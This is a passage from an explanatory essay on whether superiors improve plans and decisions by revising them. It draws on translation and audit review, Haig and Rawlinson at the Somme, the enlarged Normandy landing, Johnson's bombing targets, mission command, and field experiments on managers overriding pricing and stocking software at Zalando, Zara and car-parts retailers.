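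An overall quality score can hide how a reviser reached it. Peter Arthern, who ran English translation at the Council of the European Communities, argued in *Four Eyes Are Better than Two* (1987) for counting the errors a reviser leaves in separately from those she puts in. The studies give different answers for each count:

- **Errors corrected.** Revisers with the original correct more. The largest difference should be in errors of meaning, since a slip in spelling or grammar is visible either way.
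- **Errors missed.** Professionals miss errors even with the original in front of them. Alexander Künzli recorded ten translators thinking aloud as they revised, for *Translation Revision* (2007), and they left mistakes in the text.
- **Errors introduced.** Künzli's translators also made needless changes, and some of their changes made the text worse. A reviser who has the original can at least check her new wording against it.

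In an invented example, a careful translator hands in a text with four errors, three of meaning and one of grammar. A reviser without the original corrects the grammar, misses the other three errors and introduces two while polishing the style. The text now has five errors but reads more smoothly, so the client is less likely to suspect that anything is wrong. A reviser with the original might correct the grammar and two of the errors of meaning but introduce one new error, leaving two in total.

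As with the flawed plans discussed earlier, even the first reviser could improve a weak translation by correcting most of its grammar, though she missed every error of meaning. Revising without the original therefore makes most sense when the translator's main weakness is writing in the target language.

### Evidence from outside the draft

Someone revising a translation can check it against the original, which settles most questions about meaning. The Federal Reserve's committee can't check a forecast this way, because next year's inflation rate doesn't exist yet. Its members can only add other evidence, such as Greenspan's conversations with companies, or their own opinion of the evidence the staff has already used. Each committee forecast combines the views of up to about 18 people, but they have all read the same staff forecast first, so their views may be too similar for averaging to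 help much.

An audit reviewer is in between, because the invoices and bank statements exist but she usually reads the working papers, in which her subordinate has chosen what to record. In *The Effect of Audit Seniors' Decisions on Working Paper Documentation and on Partners' Decisions* (1999), David Ricchiute found that seniors tended to document evidence that fitted the conclusion they had reached, and that this influenced the partners who relied on their papers. Like revisers without the original, the partners could check whether the papers supported the conclusion, but not whether the senior had left out evidence against it.

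A superior in this position can learn more from a few original documents than from another careful reading of the file. If she picks 20 invoices at random herself and compares them with the accounts, her subordinate can't influence which ones she sees. If one invoice in ten is wrong, she has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one bad invoice. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the chance falls to 18 per cent, so a clean sample doesn't prove that the file is sound.

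A superior also has to understand the material she reviews. In *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (2002), Vincent Owhoso, William Messier and John Lynch gave auditors banking or health care files with planted errors. Auditors found more errors when the client belonged to the industry they specialised in. A manager who knows only hospitals may therefore get little help from a bank's loan records.

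## What does military experience show about commanders who rewrite plans?

In the best-documented military cases, commanders improved plans when they could add troops and equipment that the planners had no power to obtain, and did harm when they demanded more from the same resources. There are too few cases to show how often revision helps. They are also harder to judge than an audit, because a commander has no invoices to check a plan against and the enemy tries to make it fail.

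### Rawlinson's plan for the Somme

In 1916 the British and French agreed to attack the German trenches on both sides of the River Somme in northern France. General Sir Douglas Haig commanded the British armies there. His subordinate Sir Henry Rawlinson commanded the Fourth Army, which was to make most of the British attack. Rawlinson favoured a method he called "bite and hold". The infantry would seize a strip of trenches that the artillery had already smashed, then defend it while the Germans lost men trying to win it back.

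According to *Haig versus Rawlinson* (2006), an analysis written for serving officers, Rawlinson's first plan covered a front of about 20,000 yards but went only 1,000 to 2,000 yards deep. *Lethal Dialectic* (Farrell-Vinay, 2024), which draws on the army's archives, reports that Rawlinson submitted the plan on 3 April and doubted that gaining another two or three kilometres would justify the losses. Haig thought the army could do better than take two sets of trenches and kill Germans, and he wanted to fight the enemy in the open. In his written instructions he asked for a deeper advance, a shorter bombardment and more use of cavalry, but he offered Rawlinson no extra troops.

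*Haig versus Rawlinson* concludes that Haig doubled the distance to the first objective and so halved the intensity of the bombardment, because the same guns had to destroy twice as much. Rawlinson argued against the change, but he muddled his case and did not press it hard enough.

Rawlinson did get his way on the length of the bombardment. Haig had wanted five or six hours of very heavy fire, to give the Germans little warning. Rawlinson didn't have enough guns for that and planned for five days, which bad weather stretched to a week. Haig's deep advance depended on surprise, while Rawlinson's long bombardment suited a shallow advance. The final plan combined the deep advance with the long bombardment, so it lacked both surprise and enough shells for each yard of trench.

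Haig and Rawlinson had produced a similar mixture of two plans before, at Neuve Chapelle in March 1915. Haig wanted a large operation and Rawlinson a limited one. Rawlinson's men took their first objectives within four hours, but he had largely declined to plan for the next objective, and the attack on it failed. Combining parts of two battle plans may work worse than following either one.

The infantry attacked on 1 July. They captured the village of Montauban in the south, a mile behind the German front line (Ministry of Defence, *Battle of the Somme*, 2016), but the attack failed in most other places. It was the worst day in the British army's history, with about 57,000 casualties, more than 19,000 of them killed.

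### How much harm did Haig's changes do?

The historian Hugh Sebag-Montefiore thinks the disaster happened mainly because the two generals failed to agree on a sensible plan. Haig insisted on attacking the second German line as well as the first, so the artillery could not subdue the troops in the first.

Other failures had nothing to do with Haig's revision. Two-thirds of the shells were shrapnel, which did little harm to men in deep dugouts, and around 30 per cent of the shells may have failed to explode, according to the National Army Museum. Sebag-Montefiore adds that captured British soldiers had told the Germans what was coming, and that the Germans intercepted a message from Rawlinson wishing his men luck. A corps commander also blew up a large mine ten minutes before the attack, which alerted the defenders.

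Rawlinson made serious mistakes of his own. By 30 June he had evidence that many German guns and dugouts had survived, and he believed Haig's objectives were out of reach, but he still ordered the attack. His army's artillery plan didn't require smoke screens, which had worked well the year before, and it gave too little attention to the German guns. *Haig versus Rawlinson* attributes both faults in the plan partly to Haig's deeper objectives, which left only 168 guns to fire at the German artillery. The Germans still had more than 800 guns on the day of the attack.

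Rawlinson described the front as about 20,000 yards long, but Farrell-Vinay measured the British trenches between the same two villages at more than 25,000 yards. If Rawlinson had shared out his shells using the shorter figure, each yard would have received a fifth less than he expected, even under his own plan. Haig rewrote the part of the plan that depended on judgment, but he missed this error and repeated it to the French. He could have caught it by measuring the front on the map with a strip of paper marked with the map's scale.

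Rawlinson may also have been responsible for some of the scattering of fire. After Haig's review, his artillery adviser reissued the list of tasks for the heavy guns. Farrell-Vinay found that the adviser moved guns from one corps to another but left Rawlinson's targets unchanged. Haig may still have been responsible for some of the scattering, since the army revised its bombardment programme again in June, but the finding makes it harder to say how many shells his changes took away from the front line.

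There is also some doubt about how thin the Somme bombardment was. *Haig versus Rawlinson* compares it unfavourably with Neuve Chapelle, where the artillery wrecked many of the trenches and cut the wire. Farrell-Vinay gives the planned number of shells from two common types of howitzer for every ten yards of trench as about 4 in half an hour at Neuve Chapelle and about 93 in five days on the Somme. The Somme plan therefore provided more than 20 times as many shells, but at about a tenth of the hourly rate. Both figures matter, because destroying dugouts depends more on the total and keeping defenders under cover depends more on the rate.

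### Orders that never reached the trenches

Haig was still revising the plan ten days before the attack. Encouraged by the French, he ordered preparations for an advance on Bapaume, a town beyond the third German line. Rawlinson's headquarters sent out the new orders. But according to Farrell-Vinay, the corps commanders kept using a map from April and did not change their own plans.

Haig's subordinates had little time to act on his changes. An order took at least 36 hours to get from a division's headquarters to the officer commanding a platoon of a few dozen men, and divisions issued 81 planning documents in the final week. Even a good change would have reached many of the men too late for them to practise it. Historians who compare Haig's written plan with the result can therefore credit or blame him for changes that nobody carried out.

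Farrell-Vinay suggests that Rawlinson had learned to manage his superior by putting up a reasoned objection, appearing to give way and then ignoring the parts he disliked. This meant keeping his intentions vague, which left his corps commanders without a clear plan. Sebag-Montefiore gives a more personal reason for Rawlinson's weak resistance. After Neuve Chapelle, Rawlinson had unfairly blamed a junior general for his own mistake, and Haig had saved him from dismissal. He couldn't oppose the man who had rescued him under the unwritten rules of their class.

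Both explanations are guesses about motive, but each describes a loss of candour much like the one in the economic models. Junior officers also had reason to keep quiet, because the tactical notes that Rawlinson's army issued in May warned that criticism of superiors would rebound on the critics.

### The defence of Haig

Haig didn't choose the place or time of the attack. The French were the senior partners and wanted an attack where the two armies met. They also needed help soon, because the Germans had attacked Verdun in February. According to the National Army Museum's *Battle of the Somme*, Haig had no option but to fight on the Somme.

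Haig also had a sensible reason for setting distant objectives. According to an account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, he feared that the army would miss early opportunities and have to attack the same positions after German reinforcements had arrived. He wanted his commanders to prepare for several degrees of success. The capture of Montauban suggests that such opportunities existed, at least in the south. Rawlinson admitted to Lord Kitchener, the war minister, that bite and hold would force the Germans back only very slowly and wouldn't bring a decisive victory.

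The battle did relieve the French. On 11 July the German commander, facing the attack on the Somme and a Russian offensive in the east, halted his offensive at Verdun. But a shallower attack might have had the same effect with fewer losses. Haig could also have prepared for success without making the guns cover the distant objectives on the first day, for example by keeping troops in reserve and having a separate plan for the places where the first attack succeeded.

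### The attack of 14 July

Two weeks later the two men disagreed again. Rawlinson wanted to attack the German second line on a ridge near the village of Bazentin. Some of his troops would have to cross more than 1,000 yards of open ground, so he proposed to assemble them close to the German trenches at night and attack at dawn.

Haig objected that the men lacked training and discipline and that few staff officers had experience of such work. He doubted they could manage it even in a peacetime exercise. His fears were reasonable, since a smaller night attack had failed on 3 July after German machine-gunners saw the infantry. He proposed that one corps attack first, where the gap was narrower, then turn sideways to clear the way for the other.

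This time Rawlinson held firm, with the support of his corps commanders. After two days of argument Haig gave way, on condition that the troops built strongpoints and protected their flanks. According to Weapons and Warfare, he also insisted that Rawlinson redouble his efforts to suppress the German artillery. The account is unsigned and other histories give this demand less prominence. If it is accurate, the demand was useful because it addressed the plan's greatest danger, that German shells would catch thousands of men in the open, without changing the method of attack.

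The infantry surprised the Germans and held most of the ridge by mid-morning. The British had about 9,000 casualties in four days of fighting. The historians Robin Prior and Trevor Wilson compared the two bombardments in *Command on the Western Front* (1992), and *Haig versus Rawlinson* repeats their figures. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the rows above.

| | 1 July | 14 July |
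|---|---|---|
| Guns | 1 | two-thirds as many |
| Length of German trench to destroy | 1 | one-eighteenth as much |
| Length of bombardment | 7 days | 3 days |
| Guns per yard of trench | 1 | 12 times as many |
| Shells per yard, if each gun fired at the same daily rate | 1 | about 5 times as many |

The difference looks smaller when measured only by the width of the attack, without counting the successive lines of trenches. The Observation Post's *14th July* gives one gun for every 20 yards of front on the first occasion and one for every 6 on the second.

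These figures support Rawlinson's belief that artillery should determine how far the infantry tried to advance. They don't prove that his April plan would have worked on 1 July. The trenches at Bazentin had fewer deep dugouts, two weeks of fighting had worn down the defenders, and the British gained surprise, which they had lacked before, by approaching in the dark. Rawlinson had also stopped following his own principle by then. He ordered three cavalry divisions to break through to a distant line, perhaps because he felt he had wasted his cavalry on 1 July. Most of the cavalry did not cross the wet, broken ground in time.

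### Enlarging the Normandy landing

The Allied plan to invade France in 1944 is the best-known example of a revision that historians judge a success. Frederick Morgan, a British general, drew up the first version in 1943, before the supreme commander had been appointed. Morgan's superiors had told him how many landing craft he could count on, and he proposed to land three divisions from the sea on about 30 miles of the Normandy coast.

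Dwight Eisenhower, the new supreme commander, and Bernard Montgomery, who would command the landing troops, both thought this was too weak. Montgomery read the plan at the end of December and wrote his criticisms within a day. He thought the front was so narrow that later troops would get in each other's way on the beaches, and that the Germans could contain the landing too easily. In January 1944 they enlarged the landing to five seaborne divisions on about 50 miles of coast, with more airborne troops.

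Montgomery knew much less about the plan's details than Morgan's staff, who had worked on them for months. But he and Eisenhower had led the Sicily landing the summer before, when seven divisions came ashore in the first assault, so they had seen what happens on a crowded beach. They also knew they could ask for more ships. Gordon Harrison's official American history, *Cross-Channel Attack* (1951), shows how much the argument over the landing's size depended on the supply of landing craft.

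Eisenhower got the extra craft by persuading his superiors to postpone the invasion from May to June, which gave the factories another month to build them, and to delay a landing in southern France that needed the same vessels. Morgan had no power to do either. Eisenhower had the advantage, described earlier, of overseeing several plans at once.

Haig doubled the depth of the first advance without adding guns, so each target received half as much fire. Eisenhower and Montgomery lengthened the front by about two-thirds but increased the seaborne divisions by the same proportion, so each division still had about ten miles of front. Their planners also had more than four months to rework the shipping tables, air support and supplies, whereas Haig made his last changes ten days before the attack.

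It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to better judgment. Morgan knew his force was small, and Winston Churchill had already asked for a larger one in August 1943. If Morgan had been allowed more landing craft at the start, he might have written something close to the final plan. In that case, the revision's direct effect came mainly from lifting a limit his superiors had imposed.

No one can say what the three divisions in Morgan's original plan would have achieved. The landing succeeded with five, but the Americans came close to failure at Omaha, one of the beaches in his plan. Without the extra beach to the west, the Germans could have sent more troops there. Or they might have kept their reserves elsewhere, believing that so small a landing was a feint.

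### Choosing targets from the White House

Haig and Eisenhower changed plans before a battle, but President Lyndon Johnson kept intervening during the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968. The Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed targets, and Johnson and a few civilian advisers decided which ones pilots could attack. They often chose over lunch on Tuesdays, and no military officer regularly attended until late 1967. They also set zones in advance around Hanoi, the port of Haiphong and the Chinese border where pilots needed special permission to bomb.

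Johnson worried most that China would enter the war, as it had in Korea in 1950 when American troops approached its border. His generals understood the targets better than he did, but he was responsible for this risk, which their plan didn't cover. China sent anti-aircraft crews and engineers to help North Vietnam but stayed out of the ground war. Johnson's control may have kept China out, though it might have stayed out anyway.

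The bombing didn't make North Vietnam give up, and many officers blamed the restrictions. They argued that by the time a target reached the top of the list, the enemy had often had time to move supplies or bring in anti-aircraft guns. A gradual campaign also gave the North time to adapt.

Johnson's decision in June 1966 to bomb the North's oil depots, as the Joint Chiefs had long wanted, partly tested their complaint. The raids destroyed most of the large storage tanks, but the North had spread much of its fuel around the country in drums and small tanks, and it never ran seriously short. Critics of the President could reply that his delay had given the North time to disperse the fuel. The result still suggests that the military's plan would have achieved less than its planners expected.

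Mark Clodfelter argues in *The Limits of Air Power* (1989) that heavier bombing probably wouldn't have won the Vietnam War under President Johnson. The communist forces in the South fought mostly as guerrillas and needed few outside supplies that bombers could cut off. Heavier bombing in 1972 had more effect, but by then the North was fighting with tanks and artillery that used a lot of fuel and ammunition. If Clodfelter is right, Johnson spent his time choosing targets when the larger fault was the belief that bombing could decide such a war, and he could have approved every target on the list and still lost.

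### Mission command

Many armies now teach mission command, which should make such interventions less common. A superior tells her subordinates the goal, the reason for it and the resources they have, then lets them choose how to achieve it. If circumstances change, they can depart from the plan as long as they serve its purpose.

The practice developed in the Prussian army during the nineteenth century, after Napoleon crushed the older, more rigid army in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who ran the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, directed armies too large and spread out for one man to watch. He expected no plan to survive long after the first serious encounter with the enemy, so he thought an order should contain only what subordinates couldn't decide for themselves.

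This freedom also allowed subordinates to disrupt their superior's plans. In August 1870, at the start of the war with France, a Prussian division attacked strong French positions at Spicheren before Moltke was ready for a battle. Neighbouring units marched toward the gunfire and won, but they suffered heavy losses and disrupted his larger plan. Mission command depends on subordinates who understand the purpose as their superior does, and the Prussians spent decades training officers to do so.

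In *Command in War* (1985), the Israeli historian Martin van Creveld explains why the method can work. A commander who faces uncertainty can try to collect and process more information, or can divide the task into parts that people can carry out with less information. The first approach often fails because the extra reports take time to write, send and read, and the battle has changed by the time the commander responds. The second lets the people closest to the events resolve some of the uncertainty by looking for themselves.

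The afternoon of 14 July 1916 shows how a delay could waste an opportunity. Some British officers walked up to High Wood, beyond the ridge they had just captured, and met no resistance. Their divisional commander asked to send in a brigade. His superiors told him to wait for the cavalry, which didn't attack until the evening. By then the Germans had returned to part of the wood, and the British took two more months to capture all of it. The superiors had reason to be careful because Germans were still fighting in a nearby village, but they were relying on reports that were hours old.

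Van Creveld wants commanders to seek out information rather than wait for it. He describes how Napoleon and others used a "directed telescope", meaning trusted officers whom they sent to look closely at one part of the army, bypassing the usual reports. This let commanders check part of the army independently, much as an auditor chooses which invoices to inspect.

Eitan Shamir compared the American, British and Israeli armies in *Transforming Command* (2011) and found that all three had written mission command into their official doctrine but practised it unevenly. If one mistake can damage an officer's career, he has good reason to ask permission, and the general who will answer for the mistake has good reason to interfere. Better communications make interfering easier, since a general can now watch a patrol on a screen. Shamir concluded that armies couldn't copy the Prussian method without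 also changing how they train, promote and trust their officers.

His evidence comes from documents, interviews and history, so it can't show how much better these armies would have fought if they had followed their doctrine. But the gap he describes between doctrine and practice is old. According to *Haig versus Rawlinson*, Haig's headquarters assured its army commanders in August 1916 that it didn't intend to restrict their choice of methods, but in the same document it gave them detailed instructions for carrying out the attack. Earlier instructions had specified how many sandbags each man should carry.

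Haig's staff could point out that their subordinates were inexperienced. None of the five men who led British armies in France in mid-1916 had commanded anything larger than a division two years earlier, and many of the soldiers were recent volunteers. A superior may get worse results by letting untrained people choose their own methods than by giving them precise orders. But if the orders are always precise, those people will have little chance to learn.

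### The case for interfering

Eliot Cohen, an American political scientist, is the strongest opponent of leaving generals alone. In *Supreme Command* (2002), he studied four wartime civilian leaders: Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion. All four questioned their commanders closely, including on technical matters, and sometimes overruled them. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue" because both sides speak frankly but the civilian has the last word.

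He rejects the idea that politicians should set the aims and leave the methods to professionals. Military choices can have political results, as Kennedy and Johnson both recognised. Generals also disagree with one another, so a leader who defers to them still has to decide which to believe. And experts can share a mistaken assumption that an outsider is more likely to question.

Cohen gives the example of a 1941 exercise in which British officers assumed that the Germans had landed five divisions, with tanks, on the Norfolk coast. Churchill asked how many ships this had taken and what the navy and air force had been doing meanwhile. He added that he would be glad if the same officers would work out how to land a similar British force in France. He could see that their assumption needed justifying without knowing more about landings than they did, and he left them to find the answer without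 rewriting anything himself.

Many of the interventions Cohen admires are searching questions, so his evidence supports questioning plans more strongly than revising them, although his leaders also dismissed generals and imposed decisions. He interprets Vietnam differently from the officers who complained about the White House. In his view, Johnson and his advisers argued about individual targets but did too little to challenge the strategy or replace generals whose methods weren't working.

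Cohen chose four leaders whose countries won or survived their wars. Adolf Hitler also cross-examined his generals on technical details and overruled them, sometimes successfully early in the war but later with terrible results for his army. A study that included him, along with less famous leaders who interfered or held back, might find that close questioning increases the effect of a leader's judgment, whether good or bad. Cohen's leaders also tolerated contradiction, and Hitler increasingly didn't, so a general's freedom to argue back may matter as much as the questions.

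### What a few famous battles can't tell us

Every case here is subject to selection bias, because historians write about battles like the Somme and Normandy for their dramatic outcomes, whether disaster or triumph. They rarely mention a commander who moved a supply dump or added a battalion with no obvious effect. If most revisions are small and harmless, famous cases will exaggerate both the benefits and the dangers of revising plans.

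People also judge a decision by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), where participants rated the same medical decision as better when the patient survived than when he died. If German shells had caught Rawlinson's men in the open on the night of 13 July, historians might now praise Haig's caution and call Rawlinson's persistence reckless.

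The enemy's reactions make it even harder to compare a revised plan with the original. No archive can show how the Germans would have responded to Rawlinson's April plan or to a landing by three divisions. Even if two plans face the same opponent, the less sensible one may succeed because the opponent expected the other.

Controlled experiments avoid some of these difficulties, but few concern the revision of plans. The US Department of Defense sponsored a computer game called ELICIT, in which 17 people receive 68 pieces of information about an imaginary terrorist attack and have to work out who will attack what, where and when. In one version, they work in four teams under team leaders and a coordinator, and see only part of what the others post. In the other, they have no leader and can see everything. Tara Leweling and Mark Nissen (2007) reported that the leaderless groups did better.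 But the versions differed in access to information as well as in authority, and nobody in either was allowed to rewrite someone else's answer.

Older experiments with small groups suggest that the best arrangement depends on the task. Marvin Shaw's review, *Communication Networks* (1964), compared groups that had to pass messages through one central person with groups whose members could communicate more freely. The centralised groups were faster in 14 of 18 comparisons on simple tasks, such as finding the one symbol that everybody's card had in common, but the freer groups were faster in all 18 comparisons on harder problems. Shaw thought this was because the person in the centre became overloaded, which fits van Creveld's argument. But these groups had only a few members and faced no enemy, and the person in the centre often had no more authority than the others.

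A staff college could test this more directly by collecting draft plans from its students, having senior officers revise a random half, and playing all of them in war games against opponents who don't know which were revised. It could also tell some students beforehand that a senior officer would revise their work, and see whether they wrote worse plans or hid their doubts. The results would depend on how well the game's rules represent a battle, but each revised draft could be played both with and without its revisions.

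## Do people who override algorithms improve the decisions?

Companies can test their managers' changes to an algorithm's decisions by carrying out some and ignoring others, a kind of test that armies lack. Human changes raised profit by about 5 per cent in one field experiment on stocking spare parts and cut it by about 6 per cent in another. Both figures are averages over changes that helped a lot and changes that did little good or some harm, and researchers have had some success in telling the two kinds apart.

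### Large cuts and small increases

Much of the evidence on overrides comes from logs of sales forecasts. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. Planners' adjustments to the software's forecasts improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to bring larger improvements, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Planners were much more likely to improve a forecast when they lowered it than when they raised it. Upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, with sales falling below even the software's original forecast.

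The size of an adjustment may matter because it reflects how much the planner knows. A planner who hears that a supermarket is about to stop stocking a product will cut its forecast sharply, while one who has heard nothing but thinks the figure looks a little low will add a few per cent. Moving a forecast by 5 units can bring it at most 5 units closer to the truth, so a small adjustment can't help much even when it is right, and it still takes up the planner's time. Fildes and colleagues thought the poor record of upward adjustments pointed to a general bias towards optimism. Some of that optimism may be deliberate.

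The 2025 analysis by Fildes and colleagues, in which adjustments improved forecasts for just over half of the products, found the same pattern in about 147,000 forecasts. Cuts, especially large ones, typically improved accuracy, while increases were more likely to reduce it. But the researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to cues that had little or nothing to do with future sales. Cuts could help even without such information if the software tended to forecast too high.

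A company can also correct for its planners' typical bias. The 2025 analysis found that doing so made adjusted forecasts more accurate. If sales have on average come in only 40 units above the software's forecast when planners raised it by 100, the company can add 40 the next time a planner asks for 100. This works on past data, but a planner who discovers the rule may start asking for 250, like the division head who exaggerates his budget because he expects his superior to cut it.

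### Blocking managers' discounts at Zalando

Researchers can use forecast logs to check whether an adjustment was accurate, but not how it affected profit. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens et al., 2024) measured profit directly in two experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Each week, Zalando's software forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts. It then chooses the discount with the highest predicted profit, subject to a revenue target and limits on how fast and how far a price can fall.

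Category managers can replace the software's discount with a deeper one. Each manager specialises in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and may notice a change in fashion before it shows up in the sales figures. But an average category contains about 39,000 products, and managers always propose the same discount for every country, even where demand differs. A second group of managers approves the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only whether the overall discount level suits each country's targets.

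The researchers wanted to predict which discounts would do badly before trying them. They ranked the discounts by the difference between the profit margin the company's software forecast at the manager's price and the margin it forecast at its own price.

An invented example shows how such a ranking can work. A pair of shoes costs the company 40 euros, and the software prices it at 80 in Germany and Spain. The manager wants to charge 60 in both. In Germany, the software forecasts weekly sales of 10 pairs at 80 euros, for a profit of 400, or 15 pairs at 60, for a profit of 300. In Spain, it forecasts 4 pairs at 80, for a profit of 160, or 12 pairs at 60, for a profit of 240. The software would have set the Spanish price at 60 itself if the company didn't limit how far it can cut a price in one week. The manager's discount therefore ranks low in Germany and high in Spain.

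The first experiment covered only the discounts in the bottom half of the ranking, on about 32,900 products in 12 countries. For 15 days the researchers blocked these discounts for some randomly chosen groups of similar products and allowed them for others. The managers who proposed the discounts didn't know about the experiment, so it measured only the direct effect of their changes. The second experiment covered Zalando's whole range of about 650,000 products in eight countries. For 13 days the researchers blocked all discounts that managers proposed, whatever their rank, for a random share of the range.

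| Products compared | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: discounts in the bottom half of the ranking | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all products with an approved discount | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Of these, the half ranked lower | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Of these, the half ranked higher | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |
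| Second experiment: the whole range | −0.3% | −6% | −4% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |

Blocking the managers' low-ranked discounts greatly increased profit in the first experiment. The figure of 237 per cent makes the gain look larger than it was, because the researchers measured it against a small total. With the managers' discounts in place, half of these products would have made money and half would have lost it, so the profits and losses partly cancelled out.

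In the second experiment, blocking the high-ranking discounts cut the profit on those products by about a third. A company would therefore probably do better by blocking only the low-ranking discounts than by accepting or blocking every discount. The second experiment's estimate for the low-ranking half is too imprecise to confirm this, so the evidence for blocking those discounts comes mainly from the first experiment.

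The large fall in revenue in the second experiment applies only to products for which managers had approved a discount. Managers' discounts account for about 15 per cent of Zalando's revenue, so losing 38 per cent of that would reduce the total by about 6 per cent. The estimated fall of 4 per cent for the whole range is consistent with this, but also with no change.

The ranking relies on the same forecasts that the managers are trying to improve on, so it will undervalue a discount if the manager has spotted a trend that the forecasts miss. Huelden and colleagues think it works for two other reasons. It catches discounts that suit one country but not another, and it identifies cases where the company's limits have kept the software from making a cut that its own forecasts support. In those cases a manager who understands the market can safely go beyond the limit. On this account, the best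 overrides were those where the manager and the forecasts agreed on a cut that the limits had blocked.

Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happened to the clothes that didn't sell. A coat that stays at full price for two weeks in February may need a much deeper discount in March, so blocking a discount could be less profitable overall than it appeared in the short term.

### Two experiments with spare parts

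Shops that sell car parts have room for only a small share of the parts that drivers might need. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), a retailer's software recommended removing products that were selling poorly from stores. The company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations.

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products. The researchers randomly assigned stores to follow either the buyers' decisions or the software's. Stores that followed the buyers made 5.77 per cent less profit than those that followed the software. For products new to the market, however, the buyers' decisions raised profit by more than 23 per cent. These products were only a small part of the range, so they had little effect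 on total profit.

Software has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, but buyers can ask the manufacturer about it. While a new car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts from the dealer, who orders them from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer knows which parts are failing before independent shops see any demand. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers often exchange this kind of information.

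In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, the experiment that found a gain of 4.92 per cent, merchants instead changed the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, and the algorithm then worked out the stock. In theory this avoids the problem, described earlier, of changing one part of a plan and forgetting the others. A merchant who expects a part to sell 30 units rather than 20 only has to enter 30, and the software recalculates the stock for every store.

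The two experiments differed in several ways besides whether people changed the algorithm's inputs or its outputs, so we can't conclude from them that people should change only the inputs.

| | Overriding decisions (2020) | Adjusting forecasts (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the software proposed | Which poorly selling products to remove | How much demand to expect |
| What people changed | The decision to remove a product | The forecast, before the software planned the stock |
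| Direction of the changes | Towards keeping products | Up and down, almost cancelling out on average |
| Groups compared | Stores | Apparently products |
| Products covered | More than 30,000 | 17,476 |
| Effect of people's changes on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |

In the 2020 experiment, a buyer who overrode the software could err only by keeping a product that should have been dropped. If buyers dislike dropping products they chose, they will make that mistake often. Merchants who could raise or lower a forecast had less built-in bias. The software's proposals may also have been better in one experiment than in the other, leaving people less to correct. A fair test would use one set of merchants and products and randomly assign whether the merchants could change the forecast or the final stock.

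*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* compared several ways of using human judgment in forecasts, in the laboratory and in a company. It found that a method that learned how much weight to give people's judgment was more accurate than either letting them adjust the software's forecast or feeding their judgment into the model as another input. How the software uses a person's judgment may matter more than whether she gives it before or after the software makes its forecast.

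The 2025 experiment also shows where the merchants' gain came from. In the web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, the researchers work out when an adjustment reduces a forecast's error. Let *e* be the software's error and *h* the change that the merchant makes. The variance of the new error is

var(*e*) + var(*h*) + 2 cov(*e*, *h*)

Adjustments add variance, so they improve the forecast only if they offset enough of the software's errors to outweigh it. The covariance between the adjustment, *h*, and the software's error must be negative and larger in magnitude than half of var(*h*). A merchant with useful private information can still make the forecast worse, because the noise in her adjustment may outweigh the useful part.

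In the experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,770. By the same formula, the best uniform fraction of each change to make was 87 per cent, which would have reduced the variance only slightly more, by about 1,806. On average, these merchants seem to have given their own information about the right weight, unlike the people in advice experiments who give their own opinion too much. They also shifted the forecasts by only 0.32 units on average, so correcting a general bias explains almost none of the gain. These results are better evidence of private information than most studies of forecasts provide.

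The fifth of products that earned the most gross margin accounted for 97 per cent of the net increase in profit from the merchants' changes. For products between the 20th and 40th percentiles of gross margin, the changes reduced profit. The researchers suggest that people work harder at a forecast when more money depends on it. Yet for established products, merchants changed 79 per cent of the low-margin forecasts and 82 per cent of the high-margin ones. They could have left most of the low-margin forecasts to the software without losing profit.

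As in the earlier experiment, people helped most with new products. The merchants cut the average squared error for these by about 60 per cent and left it almost unchanged for established ones. But only 521 of the 17,476 products were new.

### Pressure, workload and the wrong measure

People also override algorithms for reasons that have little to do with knowing more. Jennifer Choi and three colleagues studied another car-parts retailer, where managers could change the software's decisions about what each store should stock. According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, managers changed about 48 per cent of the recommendations in one product category. They made a change they probably shouldn't have in 38 per cent of all cases, so nearly four in five overrides were probably mistakes. But managers did improve on the software when a product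 was new or its demand was hard to predict.

Some of the worst overrides came from managers trying to please store owners. The retailer supplied its own stores and independently owned ones, whose owners worried about tying up cash in stock and suspected the software of being a sales ploy. When managers overrode the software, they reduced the stock 7 per cent of the time for the company's own stores and 37 per cent of the time for independent stores. The reductions for independent stores often removed products that would probably have sold. The managers' extra information about what the owners wanted didn't help them predict what customers would buy.

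Managers may also override an algorithm because they are focusing on the wrong measure. At the clothing chain Zara, software recommends prices for the end-of-season sales, and a manager in each country decides whether to follow it. A trial in 2008 had raised revenue by almost 6 per cent, but managers often ignored the recommendations once the company introduced the software more widely. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found that managers, who were supposed to maximise revenue, focused more on how quickly stock was selling. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that a product would take to sell out made a manager 2.3 per cent more likely to deviate from the recommended price.

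A heavier workload made these managers more likely to override the software, even though following it would have saved time. Each additional price they had to set raised the probability of an override by 6.8 per cent. They seem to have returned to an old rule of thumb, merging price categories so that they had fewer decisions to make. Managers of franchised stores instead showed a weak tendency to leave more decisions to the software when they were busy.

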